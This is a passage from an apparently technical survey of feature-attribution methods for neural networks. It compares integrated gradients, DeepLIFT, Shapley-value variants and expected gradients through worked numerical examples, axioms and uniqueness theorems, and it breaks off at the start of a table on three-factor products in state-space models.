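A ReLU has no derivative at its corner, but this does no harm if the line meets such corners only at isolated points.

In the saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), both inputs equal α along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient for each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5, and each input gets an attribution of 0.5. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, the gradient is 1 only on the last 0.1 of the path from 0 to 10.1, so it averages 0.0099. Multiplying by the input change of 10.1 gives an attribution of 0.1. The Rescale rule gives the same attributions in both cases.

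Trained networks saturate along the line too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracks the output of an image classifier, Inception V4, as its input changes from a reference to a photograph. The score for the correct class rises while the photograph is still faint, then flattens. The large gradients all occur early on the line, so the gradient at the photograph itself reflects only the flat part.

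*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that weighting the gradients unequally along the line generally breaks completeness. In the saturated network, counting the first half of the line twice and ignoring the second half would double both attributions, giving a total of 2 for an output of 1.

### Replacing the integral with a sum

For most networks the integral has no convenient formula, so software adds up gradients at m equally spaced points:

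IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ( x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) ),  k = 1, …, m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Too few steps can give a badly wrong answer. With 20 steps in the threshold example, only the last point lies above the threshold. It counts for 1/20 of the average, and the attribution is 0.505, about five times the correct 0.1. With 100 steps, that point counts for 1/100 and the attribution is 0.101.

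Completeness lets the user check the result by adding up the attributions, comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′), and taking more steps if the gap is large. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap is exactly the numerical error in the integral of u′. The gap measures only the error in the total, though, and errors in individual features can cancel. For F = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1), with a reference of zero, the exact attributions are 1 and −1. Ten steps give 1.1 and −1.1, which still sum to the correct total of 0.

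A stricter check tests whether individual attributions still change as the number of steps grows. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains neural networks that model the Earth's atmosphere and climate, correlates the attributions from m steps with those from 2m. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which divides the output among paths through a network, compares each contribution with its value at 512 steps. From the start, on images of the digit 3, the gap between the sum of the contributions and the output difference was below 1% of that difference. At 64 steps, the errors in single contributions were at most a hundredth of a typical contribution.

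The number of steps needed varies widely between models. In one of *GNN-VIEW*'s cases, four steps recovered 99.42% of the shift in predicted temperature, but the remaining gap varied so much between targets that the paper suggests eight. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral needed about 500 steps, and Qwen was given 1,000.

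### Where the method agrees with DeepLIFT

With one hidden layer, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule agree exactly. Write the network as

F(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · f(zⱼ),  zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ

As the input moves along the line, each zⱼ moves at constant speed from its reference value zⱼ⁰ to its actual value. Averaging f′ over α is then the same as averaging it between zⱼ⁰ and zⱼ:

∫₀¹ f′(zⱼ⁰ + αΔzⱼ) dα = (f(zⱼ) − f(zⱼ⁰)) / Δzⱼ

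The right-hand side is the Rescale slope. Both methods multiply it by the weights vⱼ and wⱼᵢ, sum over the hidden units and multiply by Δxᵢ, so they give the same attribution. In the earlier example of y = 3h₁ − 2h₂ at (2, 1), h₁ is on for the last two thirds of the line and h₂ for the first half. These fractions are the Rescale multipliers, 2/3 and 1/2, so the attributions are again 6 and 2.

A second hidden layer is enough to separate the methods. Take

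h = ReLU(x₁ − 1),  y = ReLU(h + x₂ − 1)

with input (2, 1) and reference (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1. The table shows the slopes of the two ReLUs along the line.

| Part of the line | Slope of first ReLU | Slope of second ReLU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α from 1/2 to 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| α from 2/3 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the line | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
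| Rescale rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The path from x₁ to the output passes through both ReLUs. Integrated gradients averages the product of their slopes, which gives 1/3 and an attribution to x₁ of 2 · 1/3 = 0.67. The Rescale rule averages each slope separately and multiplies the averages, which gives 1/4 and an attribution of 2 · 1/4 = 0.5. The two methods generally differ, and here integrated gradients gives the larger value because the ReLUs tend to be on at the same time.

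The attributions of x₂ also differ, 0.33 against 0.5, although its path passes through only one ReLU. They differ because the second ReLU's input no longer moves at constant speed. It rises from −1 to −0.5 during the first half of the line, while h stays at 0, and from −0.5 to 1 during the second half. So the ReLU is on for half of the distance its input covers but for only a third of the line.

The example shows why Deng and colleagues call the Rescale rule layer-wise integrated gradients. Applied to the last layer alone, integrated gradients would treat h and x₂ as the inputs and move them together in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each would get an attribution of 0.5, and the first layer would pass h's share on to x₁, which is the Rescale result. In the full network, h and x₂ don't follow that line, because h stays at 0 until x₂ reaches 0.5. The Rescale rule thus uses a separate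 straight line for each layer, while integrated gradients uses one straight line in the input space, and the network computes the hidden units' values along it.

If a ReLU network has no biases and the reference is zero, no unit switches on or off along the line from the reference to the input, so integrated gradients gives the same attributions as the Rescale rule and gradient×input at any depth. For trained networks in general, Ancona and colleagues found that the Rescale rule is usually a good approximation of integrated gradients, especially for simple models.

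### The Aumann–Shapley value

Economists used the formula behind integrated gradients long before machine learning researchers did. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players, and their result became a method for sharing costs. If a project's cost depends on how much several customers each demand, the Aumann–Shapley method raises all the demands in proportion from zero to their actual levels and charges each customer for the cost their own units add along the way. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes integrated gradients as an import of this method, just as SHAP is an import of the Shapley value.

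Sundararajan and Najmi picture the relation between the Shapley value and integrated gradients using a cube, with the reference at one corner and the input at the opposite one. The Shapley value is computed by switching features on one at a time, which traces a route along the cube's edges, and averaging over all such routes. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal. If each feature is cut into m small pieces and each piece is treated as a separate player, the Shapley routes run through a grid inside the cube, and for smooth functions they approach the diagonal as m grows.

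The function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, shows how much this matters. At (1, 3), with a reference of zero, x₁ is smaller along the whole diagonal, so integrated gradients gives x₁ the entire output of 1. The Shapley values are again 0.5 each. Splitting each feature into two pieces reduces the Shapley share of x₂ to 1/3. With three pieces the share is 1/4, and it approaches zero as the pieces shrink.

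Chen and colleagues write the Shapley value as an integral from 0 to 1 as well, which allows a direct comparison with integrated gradients. At point q, each of the other features is fully present with probability q and otherwise absent. In the example, x₂ is absent half of the time on average, and x₁ then adds nothing. Integrated gradients sets x₂ to 3α, which is always enough for x₁ to contribute. The two integrals are equal if the network is linear in each feature separately, as x₁ · x₂ is, because averaging over present and absent features then has the same effect as scaling them.

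### Which answer is better?

Suppose x₁ counts left gloves and x₂ counts right gloves, so that one left and three right gloves make one pair. Another left glove would make a second pair and another right glove would be useless, which speaks for giving the credit to x₁. But without any right gloves there would be no pair at all, which speaks for an equal split. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice somewhat subjective. (Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum at (5, 1). These would be right if an absent feature dropped out of the minimum, but with a reference of zero both values are 0.5.)

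The strongest argument for the Shapley value here is its stability. With x₂ at 3, raising x₁ from 2.9 to 3.1 raises the output from 2.9 to 3, but the integrated-gradients attribution of x₁ falls from 2.9 to 0. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 1.45 to 1.5. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, identify a common class of functions for which integrated gradients can be hypersensitive to the input in this way.

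Other functions favour integrated gradients. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the output is 216, and integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, which give x₂ more credit per unit than x₁. It is hard to see why they should differ, since the function only uses the sum. For x₁² · x₂, integrated gradients splits the product by factor, giving x₁ two thirds because it is two of the three factors, while the Shapley value splits the product equally between the two features.

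The Shapley value also requires running the network on unnatural mixtures of the input and the reference. The dimmed photographs that integrated gradients uses look more natural, but as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out, they don't come from the training data either.

### Expected gradients

Integrated gradients uses one reference. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced it with a background distribution D, usually the training data. Their method, expected gradients, is the average of integrated gradients over all references in D:

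EGᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) ]

where x′ is a random reference from D and α a random number between 0 and 1. Computing a full integral for every reference would take many gradients, so the algorithm samples both at once:

1. Draw a reference x′ and a value of α.
2. Compute the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′) and multiply it by x − x′, feature by feature.
3. Repeat, and average the results.

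With enough samples, the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the references. Erion and colleagues designed the method for use during training, where they penalised a network for undesirable attributions, such as very different scores for neighbouring pixels. One sample per training example was enough, because the errors averaged out over many training steps.

One sample is far too few to explain a single prediction. In the earlier example of ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2, with 0 and 2 as equally likely references, expected gradients converges to the correct 0.5, but a single draw gives 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The standard error is about 0.39 with five samples, the default in the Captum library, and 0.06 with 200, the default in the SHAP library. Expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients to converge because it has to average over references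 as well as along the line.

### GradientSHAP is not an estimator of Shapley values

The SHAP library implements expected gradients as GradientExplainer, and Captum implements it as GradientShap. GradientShap can add random noise to the input, but adds none by default. Both libraries describe the results as approximate SHAP values, though the SHAP documentation describes integrated gradients as "a bit different from SHAP values" and presents averaging over references as an adaptation that brings them closer.

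GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over references, whereas marginal SHAP values average single-reference Shapley values. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a reference of zero, GradientSHAP converges to 1 and 0, while the SHAP values are 0.5 and 0.5, so taking more samples does not remove the difference. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that with a single reference, GradientSHAP is just a random estimator of integrated gradients.

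Captum's documentation justifies the approximation by assuming that the features are independent and that the explanation is a sum of feature effects, but these assumptions don't make the two methods agree. Independence makes the conditional and marginal SHAP values equal, but doesn't change how either method treats the minimum. The second assumption doesn't help because every method in this family already explains the output as a sum. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) gives a more relevant condition, that the network behaves almost linearly between the reference and the input.

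*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) treats expected gradients and SHAP as separate methods with different origins. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) compares its own estimator with several earlier methods, including integrated gradients and both DeepLIFT rules. It finds that Kernel SHAP, run without regularisation, is the only one of those earlier methods that converges to the exact Shapley values.

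## Which axioms each method satisfies

There is rarely a correct answer against which to check an attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no experiment they could think of separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or of unnatural test inputs. They turned instead to axioms, properties that a reasonable method should have. Six axioms besides completeness matter here:

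- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Dummy: a feature on which the function doesn't depend gets an attribution of 0.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal attributions.
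- Consistency, from SHAP's uniqueness theorem: a feature's attribution doesn't fall unless its effect shrinks in some coalition.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.

The table assumes exact computation and uses the marginal version of the Shapley value. For methods that average over many references, their average output replaces the reference output. Lundstrom and colleagues worked out versions of the axioms for this case.

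| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Dummy | Linearity | Symmetry | Consistency | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Gradient×input | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Deep SHAP | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
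| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Expected gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Exact Shapley values | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The gradient and gradient×input lack sensitivity because of saturation. They also lack consistency. The functions y = x and y = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x) both rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so x has the same effect in both, but at x = 1 the derivative is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

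Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness doesn't imply sensitivity for every method, although Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that it does. A complete method could give the credit to a feature that hasn't changed from its reference value. The complete methods in the table can't do this, because they give 0 to any such feature. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) notes that DeepLIFT has this property, called missingness, as well as completeness.

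Integrated gradients lacks consistency because it depends on the function's values along a line, whereas consistency depends only on the outputs for each coalition of features. For example, at the input (1, 3) with a reference of zero, min(x₁, x₂) and x₁ · x₂ / 3 both output 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature therefore has the same effects in both functions, but integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole output of the first and half the output of the second. Expected gradients has the same problem.

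Exact Shapley values satisfy all seven axioms if absent features take their values from references. If conditional expectations are used instead, Shapley values do not satisfy the dummy property, because a feature the model ignores can get credit.

Deep SHAP has the same entries as the Rescale rule because it reduces to that rule for weighted sums and activation functions. Its scores differ from the Shapley values for the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), which contradicts Sarpong and Commey's description of Deep SHAP as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single reference. If it were exact for these networks, it would inherit every property of the Shapley value there.

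The Rescale rule lacks consistency, as the saturated network showed, and RevealCancel gives the same scores on that network. DeepLIFT satisfies linearity if the combined model keeps the two networks side by side and adds their outputs in a final layer. It also fails dummy, symmetry and implementation invariance, all because of the way it combines layers.

### Derivatives and finite differences

Near a given point, a differentiable function is approximately linear, and its derivatives are the coefficients of the only linear function that fits it there. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by multiplying and adding the derivatives of the individual layers. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same derivatives, even if their layers are entirely different.

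DeepLIFT's multipliers combine by a chain rule of the same form. With a single chain of units, this does no harm. If x feeds h and h feeds t, then

(Δt / Δh) · (Δh / Δx) = Δt / Δx

because Δh cancels. (Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the failure of the chain rule with this very formula, printed as an inequality, but the two sides are equal whenever Δh isn't zero.)

The trouble starts with two features. Completeness then requires

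m₁ · Δx₁ + m₂ · Δx₂ = Δt

which is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of multipliers satisfy it. DeepLIFT's rule picks one pair at each layer. Combining these choices generally gives a different pair from the one that the function as a whole would suggest, and the result depends on where the network divides the computation into layers.

### Two networks, one function

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in an appendix:

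f = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

If x₁ is at least 1, both inner expressions equal x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂). If x₁ is below 1, neither inner expression is positive, so both networks output 0. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input. The table shows the Rescale rule applied to both networks at (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0).

| | Network f | Network g |
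|---|---|---|
| ReLU that receives x₁: input | 0 → 3 | −1 → 2 |
| ReLU that receives x₁: output | 0 → 3 | 0 → 2 |
| ReLU that receives x₁: slope | 1 | 2/3 |
| ReLU that receives x₂: slope | 1 | 1 |
| Outer ReLU: input | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Outer ReLU: output | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Outer ReLU: slope | 1/2 | 1 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 3 · 1 · 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 · 2/3 · 1 = 2 |
| Attribution of x₂ | −1 · 1 · 1/2 = −0.5 | −1 · 1 · 1 = −1 |

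Both pairs add up to the output of 1, but they divide it differently.

Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the output stays at 0 for the first half and then has derivatives of 1 and −1, so the average derivatives are 0.5 and −0.5. The Shapley values are also 1.5 and −0.5. Adding x₁ raises the output by 2 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, while adding x₂ changes it by 0 if it comes first and by −1 if it comes second.

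The Rescale rule goes wrong at the outer ReLU of g. That ReLU's input is 0 on the reference and 1 on the actual input, and the rule treats the ReLU as if it were on all the way between them. But along the straight line from the reference to the actual input, x₂ takes effect before x₁ passes its threshold, so the ReLU's input first falls to −1/3 and becomes positive only after the halfway point.

RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, but it gives different scores for another equivalent pair. The first network in this pair computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and at (2, 1) RevealCancel gives 1.33 and 0.67. The second computes u = 2x₁ and v = x₁ − x₂ in a linear layer, then applies ReLU(u − v − 1), which is the same function. The ReLU's two terms are now 4 and −1 instead of 2 and 1. RevealCancel groups them separately because their signs differ, and the scores become 1.5 and 0.5. The Rescale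 rule gives 1.33 and 0.67 for both networks because rearranging linear layers doesn't affect it.

These examples also explain why DeepLIFT violates the dummy and symmetry axioms. A network that computes f − g always outputs 0, so it depends on neither feature. By linearity, the Rescale rule gives it the difference between the two sets of scores, −0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. In general, a method that satisfies both linearity and dummy must be implementation-invariant, because the difference between two equivalent networks is always 0. DeepLIFT is linear but not implementation-invariant, so it cannot satisfy dummy.

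The Rescale rule violates symmetry. Replacing x₂ with x₂/3 inside f − g and adding x₁ + x₂ gives a network that computes x₁ + x₂, which treats the features alike, but at (3, 3) the rule attributes 2.5 to x₁ and 3.5 to x₂. A similar construction from the other pair of networks shows that RevealCancel also violates symmetry.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has the same weakness. A common LRP rule gives each of two factors half of their product's relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) applies this rule to x₁ · x₂ · x₃ with an output of 24. The scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). The paper's analysis suggests that attention layers in language models may have this problem too.

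### Does the violation matter?

Sundararajan and colleagues object that the scores can depend on chance during training. A large network often has more weights than its function needs, so several sets of weights can produce the same function. Training may end at any of them, depending on the random starting point. The attributions would then differ even though the predictions are the same. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) also warns that such scores may reflect unimportant aspects of a model's structure instead of its decisions.

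One can reply that a network is a particular computation, so an explanation of how it reaches its output may reasonably depend on the steps it takes. Attributions to hidden units must depend on those steps, since at (3, 1), for example, f has a hidden unit with the value 3 and g does not. Lundstrom and colleagues, who also attribute outputs to hidden units, mention that the definition of an attribution method could be widened to include the implementation.

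The reply is weaker for input features. Shrikumar and colleagues present DeepLIFT as a way to score the inputs for a given output, and f and g give the same output for every input. The scores for f − g are harder still to defend. According to them, x₁ lowered the output and x₂ raised it, but the output never changes. The scores don't reveal a hidden conflict inside the network either. Its two halves depend on each feature in exactly the same way and cancel, so the remaining 0.5 comes from the rule.

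Still, implementation invariance gives only limited protection against chance differences between training runs. It applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, while two training runs typically produce networks that agree on most of the data and differ elsewhere. In the DNA example from the section on DeepLIFT, the two sets of weights give the same prediction for every real sequence, but with an all-zero reference, integrated gradients also scores the same letter differently under each set. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, report that SHAP and integrated gradients can give substantially different explanations after minor model updates.

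The Rescale rule's multipliers change continuously with the weights, except where a ReLU is exactly at its switching point on both the reference and the input, so the rule is not especially fragile under small weight updates. The networks f and g have very different weights. They are proof that equivalent networks can get different scores, but not that the differences are large in networks that people train.

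### What singles out integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that their axioms uniquely determine integrated gradients. Their argument starts from path methods, which add up gradients along a path, straight or not, from the reference to the input. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, use the function x₁ · x₂ to show how the choice of path affects the attributions. For a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attribution of x₁ is the area of the unit square under the path, and that of x₂ is the area above it. The areas always sum to 1, but only some paths make them equal.

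The argument relied on the claims that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, also satisfies the axioms. Researchers have since found counterexamples to both claims.

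For the first step, they relied on a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing costs. Lundstrom and colleagues found that its assumptions don't fit neural networks. In Friedman's setting, costs never fall when someone demands more, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so negative scores have to be allowed, which also allows paths that overshoot and turn back. For example, a path for x₁ · x₂ could raise x₂ from 0 to 2, then raise x₁ from 0 to 1, and finally lower x₂ to 1. The resulting scores, 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, are complete, but x₂'s score is negative even though raising x₂ never lowers the output.

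Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths with an additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their reference values towards their actual values. The methods that satisfy this axiom as well as completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are in this class.

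Lerma and Lucas's counterexample concerns the second step. Symmetry restricts a path only when two features have equal values in both the input and the reference. A method that uses a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others therefore still preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas consider their example artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line.

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for each of four sets of conditions, only integrated gradients satisfies the whole set. The Shapley value fails a condition in every set, either a different condition each time or a different form of the same one.

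| Conditions | Where the Shapley value differs |
|---|---|
| One monotone path, symmetry, independence of units | It averages over many paths |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, independence of units, proportionality | It gives 170 and 46 for (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), not 180 and 36 |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | It gives x₂ more per unit than x₁ in the same example |
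| Products of powers divided by exponent, continuity under Taylor approximation | It divides products of powers equally |

Independence of units means that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match, does not change the scores. This axiom rules out Lerma and Lucas's curves. A change of units can turn any reference into all zeros and any input that differs from it in every feature into all ones. Symmetry requires a straight line between those two points, and that line stays straight when the units are changed back.

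Proportionality applies to functions that depend only on the sum of the features. If the reference is zero, each feature's score must be proportional to its value. Symmetric monotonicity compares derivatives, unlike consistency, which compares effects in coalitions. If one feature's derivative is never smaller than another's between the reference and the input, its score per unit of change must not be smaller either. This version of the theorem covers smooth functions, and extending it to ReLU networks also requires non-decreasing positivity.

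The last set of axioms starts with simple products, such as x₁² · x₂ from the previous section, for which integrated gradients divides the credit equally among the factors. Continuity then extends this rule to every function that can be written as a Taylor series, which is an infinite sum of such products.

Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness proof, mentioned in the section on Shapley values. The second row of the table is a corrected version of that result.

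These theorems favour integrated gradients only to the extent that a user accepts the deciding axiom. Proportionality is sensible when several people invest money in a project whose return depends only on the total. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it is less obviously right for a model's features. They doubt that any single method is best, and treat the axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients is preferable.

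The proof of completeness also needed correcting. Sundararajan and colleagues stated completeness for functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions, but it rises from 0 to 1 while its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, so its gradients add up to 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions with bounded slope that are differentiable at almost every point on the line from the reference to the input.

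Integrated gradients can be undefined even for ordinary networks. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives on the line x₁ = x₂, which contains the whole path from a reference of (0, 0) to the input (1, 1). Software still returns scores for this input, but they depend on how the network computes the maximum. If the network uses x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and the software sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. If the network uses x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the scores are reversed. On such lines, the software's version of integrated gradients therefore violates both symmetry and implementation invariance.

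### A limit on complete and linear methods

A method that satisfies more axioms can still be uninformative about some questions. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, shows that a user may be unable to tell from the attributions alone whether the output rises or falls when one feature changes slightly.

One feature is enough to show the idea. Let the reference be 0 and the input 2, and suppose the user cares about values between 1.5 and 2.5. Compare two models:

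| | From 0 to 1.5 | From 1.5 to 2.5 | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | x/3 | x − 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | x | 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A's output rises around the input and B's falls, but completeness gives both an attribution of 1, so a user who relies only on the attribution cannot distinguish them. If the user answers "rising" with probability p, the answer is right for A with probability p and for B with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities sum to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and flipped a coin.

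The theorem extends this to any number of features and any two local behaviours. Its proof builds models that have the desired behaviour near the input, then changes them away from the input to give the attribution any chosen value. The models are sums of one-feature functions, so linearity makes each feature's attribution depend only on its own function, and completeness then determines the attribution's value.

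The proof assumes that at least some of the references lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, as an all-black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes the bent functions, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent. The theorem covers integrated gradients, its average over references, and marginal SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP values but say it would need a different proof.

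A method can fail in the worst case and still usually work, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study the simple models a · xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For an input of 1 and a background in which the average of xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the derivative have different signs in more than a quarter of cases.

The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. For small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether the output responds. For larger changes, running the model repeatedly works, but it can take many runs. With ten features and a model whose slope is at most 1, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, without any false alarms.

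Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from methods that satisfy these axioms. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

Bilodeau and colleagues don't mention DeepLIFT or Deep SHAP, and their theorem as stated doesn't cover either method. It applies to attribution methods that depend only on the model's input–output behaviour, the references and the input, whereas these two also depend on how the network computes its output. Both are complete, but not always linear in the theorem's sense. In the symmetry example above, the Rescale rule gave attributions of 2.5 and 3.5 for a network that computes x₁ + x₂, but linearity and completeness together require 3 and 3.

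The argument still applies to DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP. A ReLU network can compute each of the proof's one-feature functions in a separate branch. Both DeepLIFT rules and Deep SHAP then assign all of a branch's change in output to its only feature, so models A and B again get the same score. A user who knows nothing about the network except that score can't be sure of doing better than a coin flip.

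## Products, attention and normalisation: operations with several inputs

DeepLIFT's original rules cover weighted sums and nonlinearities with a single input. Many networks also multiply one activation by another. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common recurrent network, multiplies its stored values by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from its input. A gate near 0 erases a value, and a gate near 1 keeps it. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain several such products, and so do state-space models, a newer type of sequence network.

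In a weighted sum, each input has the same weight in the reference pass and the actual pass. In a product ab, a is multiplied by b, which also changes between the two passes, so a has no fixed weight. For this reason, when Ancona and colleagues showed that the Rescale rule is backpropagation with average slopes, they restricted the result to networks without multiplicative units.

### A product counted twice

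They give a simple function for which completeness fails:

y = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

At (3, 2), both factors are 2 and the output is 4. At the reference (0, 0), all three are 0. A program that overrides only the slopes of the ReLUs uses the ordinary gradient for the product, so each factor's multiplier is the other factor's value, 2. The average slopes of the ReLUs are 2/3 and 1, so the attributions are 3 · 2/3 · 2 = 4 for x₁ and 2 · 1 · 2 = 4 for x₂. They add up to 8, twice the output.

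Integrated gradients remains complete and gives 2.67 to x₁ and 1.33 to x₂.

The problem also appears in trained networks. On an LSTM that classified film reviews, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's scores diverged from those of integrated gradients and were not meaningful. They advise against using this version of DeepLIFT on such networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can work on LSTMs if it has a special rule for products, but implementing it then takes more than overriding the slopes of the nonlinearities.

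### Splitting the interaction

Suppose a changes by Δa from its reference value a⁰, and b changes by Δb from b⁰. The product y = ab then changes by

Δy = b⁰ · Δa + a⁰ · Δb + Δa · Δb

The first two terms are the effects of changing one factor alone. The last is an interaction, which appears only when both factors change. Ordinary backpropagation at the actual input gives the whole interaction to each factor and so counts it twice. The symmetric rule gives each factor half:

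C(a→y) = b⁰ · Δa + ½ · Δa · Δb = Δa · (b⁰ + b)/2

C(b→y) = a⁰ · Δb + ½ · Δa · Δb = Δb · (a⁰ + a)/2

Each factor's multiplier is therefore the average of the other factor's actual and reference values. The resulting contributions are the Shapley values of a two-player game. If a changes first, b still has its reference value and the output changes by b⁰ · Δa. If a changes second, the output changes by b · Δa. The average of these two changes is a's contribution under the symmetric rule.

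In the example, the multiplier of each factor falls from 2 to 1. The attributions become 3 · 2/3 · 1 = 2 and 2 · 1 · 1 = 2, for a total of 4. They also match the exact Shapley values of x₁ and x₂, because neither input raises the output without the other. In a deeper network, the attributions may not match the Shapley values.

### Products of three factors

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, extend DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier built on a state-space model. VMamba reads the patches of an image as a sequence, in four different directions, and carries a running state h from step to step:

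hₜ = Āₜ · hₜ₋₁ + τₜ · Bₜ · uₜ

Here uₜ is the content that arrives at step t, Āₜ determines how much of the old state is kept, and τₜ and Bₜ control how much of the new content enters. The network computes Āₜ, τₜ and Bₜ from the image, so they all differ from their reference values. The product Āₜ · hₜ₋₁ has two factors, and τₜ · Bₜ · uₜ has three.

The symmetric rule extends to y = abc. Each factor gets the whole of its own effect, half of each interaction between two factors, and a third of the interaction among all three:

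C(a→y) = b⁰c⁰ · Δa + ½ · c⁰ · Δa · Δb + ½ · b⁰ · Δa · Δc + ⅓ · Δa · Δb · Δc

These are the Shapley values for three players. One could also multiply two factors first and apply the two-factor rule twice, but the scores then depend on which two are multiplied first. Or one could change the factors in a fixed order, which assigns each interaction to whichever of its factors changes last.

The table applies these options to a product in which a goes from 1 to 2, b from 1 to 3 and c from 1 to 4, so the output rises by 23. The last column gives the rank correlation between each option's heatmaps and the symmetric rule's over 1,000 images. Kakati and Puhan produced these heatmaps by using each option for τ, B and u in the smaller of two VMamba networks.

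| Rule | Scores of a, b and c | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
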